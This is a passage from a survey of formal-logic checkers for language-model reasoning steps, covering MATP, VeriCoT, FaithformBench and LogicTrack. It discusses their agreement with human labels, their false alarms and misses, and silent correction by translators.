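| Right answer, steps don't prove it | Incomplete | Possibly right by chance |
| Wrong answer | Correct steps, wrong verdict | Faulty steps, wrong verdict |

MATP tests a step against the original premises, not against the reasons the model gave for it. Suppose a model wrote "Ben is trained, so Ana is trained" and the translator kept only the claim about Ana. The step would pass if the original premises implied that claim, even though the model's inference was bad.

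The proof test in stage 5 also accepts circular proofs. If a model states the correct conclusion as one of its steps, that step is True and is added to the collection, so the conclusion follows from the collection automatically. Under the published algorithm, a chain consisting only of "Ana is trained" counts as a complete proof that Ana is trained.

#### Agreement with human labels

The study applied MATP to 10,830 chains that ten models wrote for 1,083 problems from FOLIO, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA-OOD, a variant of PrOntoQA. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Three of the researchers labeled the steps of 600 chains by hand. They also asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge the steps without a prover. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

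| Checker | PrOntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP | 94.3% | 91.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 47.8% | 49.4% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3% | 42.4% | 37.6% |

These averages probably exaggerate MATP's lead, because macro F1 counts a rare label as much as a common one. GPT-4o, for example, scored 49.8 percent on the steps that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for PrOntoQA-OOD. If every step was correct, a judge that wrongly rejected only 0.7 percent of them would get about that score, because it would score nearly 100 percent on the label True and zero on the label it used by mistake. MATP's score of 52.2 percent on DeepSeek-R1's ProofWriter steps may be low for a similar reason. Macro F1 also doesn't show how many mistakes were false alarms and how many were misses.

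In a test with planted errors, MATP classified 198 of 200 reasoning chains correctly, compared with 180 for DeepSeek-R1 and 162 for GPT-4o. All the chains came from PrOntoQA-OOD, whose template sentences are easy to translate into formal logic.

On FOLIO, MATP gave up on 31.9 percent of the chains, compared with about 1 percent on each of the other datasets. Only about 4 points of this came from formulas that didn't run. The other 28 came from chains where the prover's result for the conclusion disagreed with the label. The problem about Carl's parent would be in this second group if its label were True. Because MATP checks its translation against the label, it can only be used on problems whose right answer is already known, and it can keep a wrong translation that happens to match the label.

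### Letting the checker add premises

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) is designed to accept sensible steps that rely on unstated facts. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as translator and Z3 as solver. When a step neither follows from what the system has already established nor contradicts it, Claude proposes supporting premises from the source text or from common sense. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model writes that he is at most 18 in 2023. Claude adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes.

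A step that still fails counts as ungrounded, contradictory or untranslatable. Without added premises, almost no chain passed: 3.3 percent on ProofWriter, 2.9 percent on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and 0.6 percent on SARA, a set of tax-law problems. With them, many more did:

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
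| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published pass rates and accuracies. Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. This is true on ProofWriter, but on BioASQ a pass raises the chance of a correct answer by only about four percentage points.

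The added premises could also justify a bad step, as "all trained people are nurses" would in the example about Ben. A language model reviewed the commonsense premises and judged 84 to 93 percent of them acceptable, depending on the dataset.

### Estimating false alarms and misses

*Beyond Correctness* gives an example of a false alarm. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is trivially true. GPT-4o translated this as "all dogs are pets", which the premises don't entail, so MATP marked a sound step as Unknown.

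Researchers can read the rejected steps to find out why the solver rejected them. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, did this with proofs that people had written for FOLIO problems. They had o3-mini translate the proofs into logic and told it to keep any mistakes. Z3 then checked whether each of 1,305 steps followed from only the premises or earlier steps that its writer had cited, and rejected 230. Of these, 191 followed from the full set of premises, so the problem was usually an incomplete citation. Ansari and Liza inspected the remaining 39 and found 21 reasoning errors, 11 translation errors and 7 faulty FOLIO formulas.

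So 18 of the 39 rejections that remained after the second test were false alarms. That is only 1.4 percent of the steps tested, but real errors were about as rare. When most steps are sound, many of the rejections will be false alarms even if the checker is accurate. Ansari and Liza had also excluded the many problems whose formulas don't support the label, and including them would probably have added false alarms.

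To look for misses, they read 50 of the accepted steps and judged 46 of the translations faithful. Three of the other four formulas claimed more than the sentence did. If the stronger claim follows from the premises, so does the weaker one, so only one of the 50 steps was a possible miss. Ansari and Liza describe FoVer, a 2025 system by Pei, Du and Jin that also combines a language model's translations with Z3 and has found annotation errors in datasets.

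False alarms can be more common when a system checks whole proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks people's natural-language proofs in Lean. Of the 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

#### When the translator repairs a bad step

Another way to find misses is to damage valid steps on purpose. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked, and had GPT-5.2 make each one wrong with a small change. They then translated both versions into Lean and had a prover try to prove or refute each statement. If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If the prover proves the translation of a damaged step, the translator has repaired the mistake, which they call silent correction.

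One damaged step assumed that 3ˣ = 5. The translator Kimina declared x a natural number, although it had declared x a real number in the undamaged version. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumption was contradictory and the false claim became provable.

All four translators trained specifically for Lean often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at preserving valid steps, was also the most likely to repair invalid ones on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that translators make these silent corrections because they are trained to produce correct Lean proofs. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected errors less often.

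The measured rates are lower bounds, because the prover can't settle every statement. The method also doesn't detect formulas that have the right truth value but the wrong meaning. A few damaged steps may still have been true, but three model judges rated 97.8 percent of the changes effective.

### Right answers with steps that fail

Step checking can reveal a right answer that the written reasoning doesn't support. In the example about Carl, answer scoring wouldn't expose the mistake about Ben, because the answer doesn't depend on it. *Beyond Correctness* found that the models had similar accuracy on PrOntoQA-OOD, but more than 96 percent of DeepSeek-R1's chains were fully sound, while Llama 3.1 8B often gave a right answer without a valid proof.

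*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still writing. If a step scores too low, the model tries again from that point. GPT-4o-mini translates the steps, and Z3 tests them. These are averages over eight datasets, first for ordinary chain of thought and then with LogicTrack:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and every step verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
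| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |

The gap between the two columns doesn't mean that most right answers came from bad reasoning. On PrOntoQA, Gemini gave the right answer 99 percent of the time, yet 64 percent of its steps failed verification. PrOntoQA's sentences are so simple that these failures are more likely to come from the checker than from the model's reasoning. False alarms also add up over a chain of steps, as translation errors do over a long text.

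Some of the increase in verified steps is to be expected, because the model rewrites steps that the same checker rejected. The increase in right answers is better evidence that the feedback helps, but that increase is large only for GPT-4o-mini.

Solver verdicts can also serve as training data. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3 to label single steps as right or wrong, then trains models on those labels to judge reasoning.

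### Steps that the model did not write

A solver can check only what the model wrote. On QASC, Qwen2.5 7B answered without writing out any reasoning and got 88 percent right, but LogicTrack had no steps to check and scored every answer as unverified. When a chain skips a step, the check can't show whether the model worked it out silently or guessed.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) avoids translating prose by having the model write its steps as formulas in Lean. Each step lists its premises and the rule it applies. But the prompt lets the model reason freely first and then asks for the formal steps as a summary, so a valid summary doesn't show that the model reached its answer through those steps.

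The written steps may not determine the model's final answer. In one ProofWriter problem, GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is white, wrote that there was evidence for this conclusion, and then gave the wrong answer.
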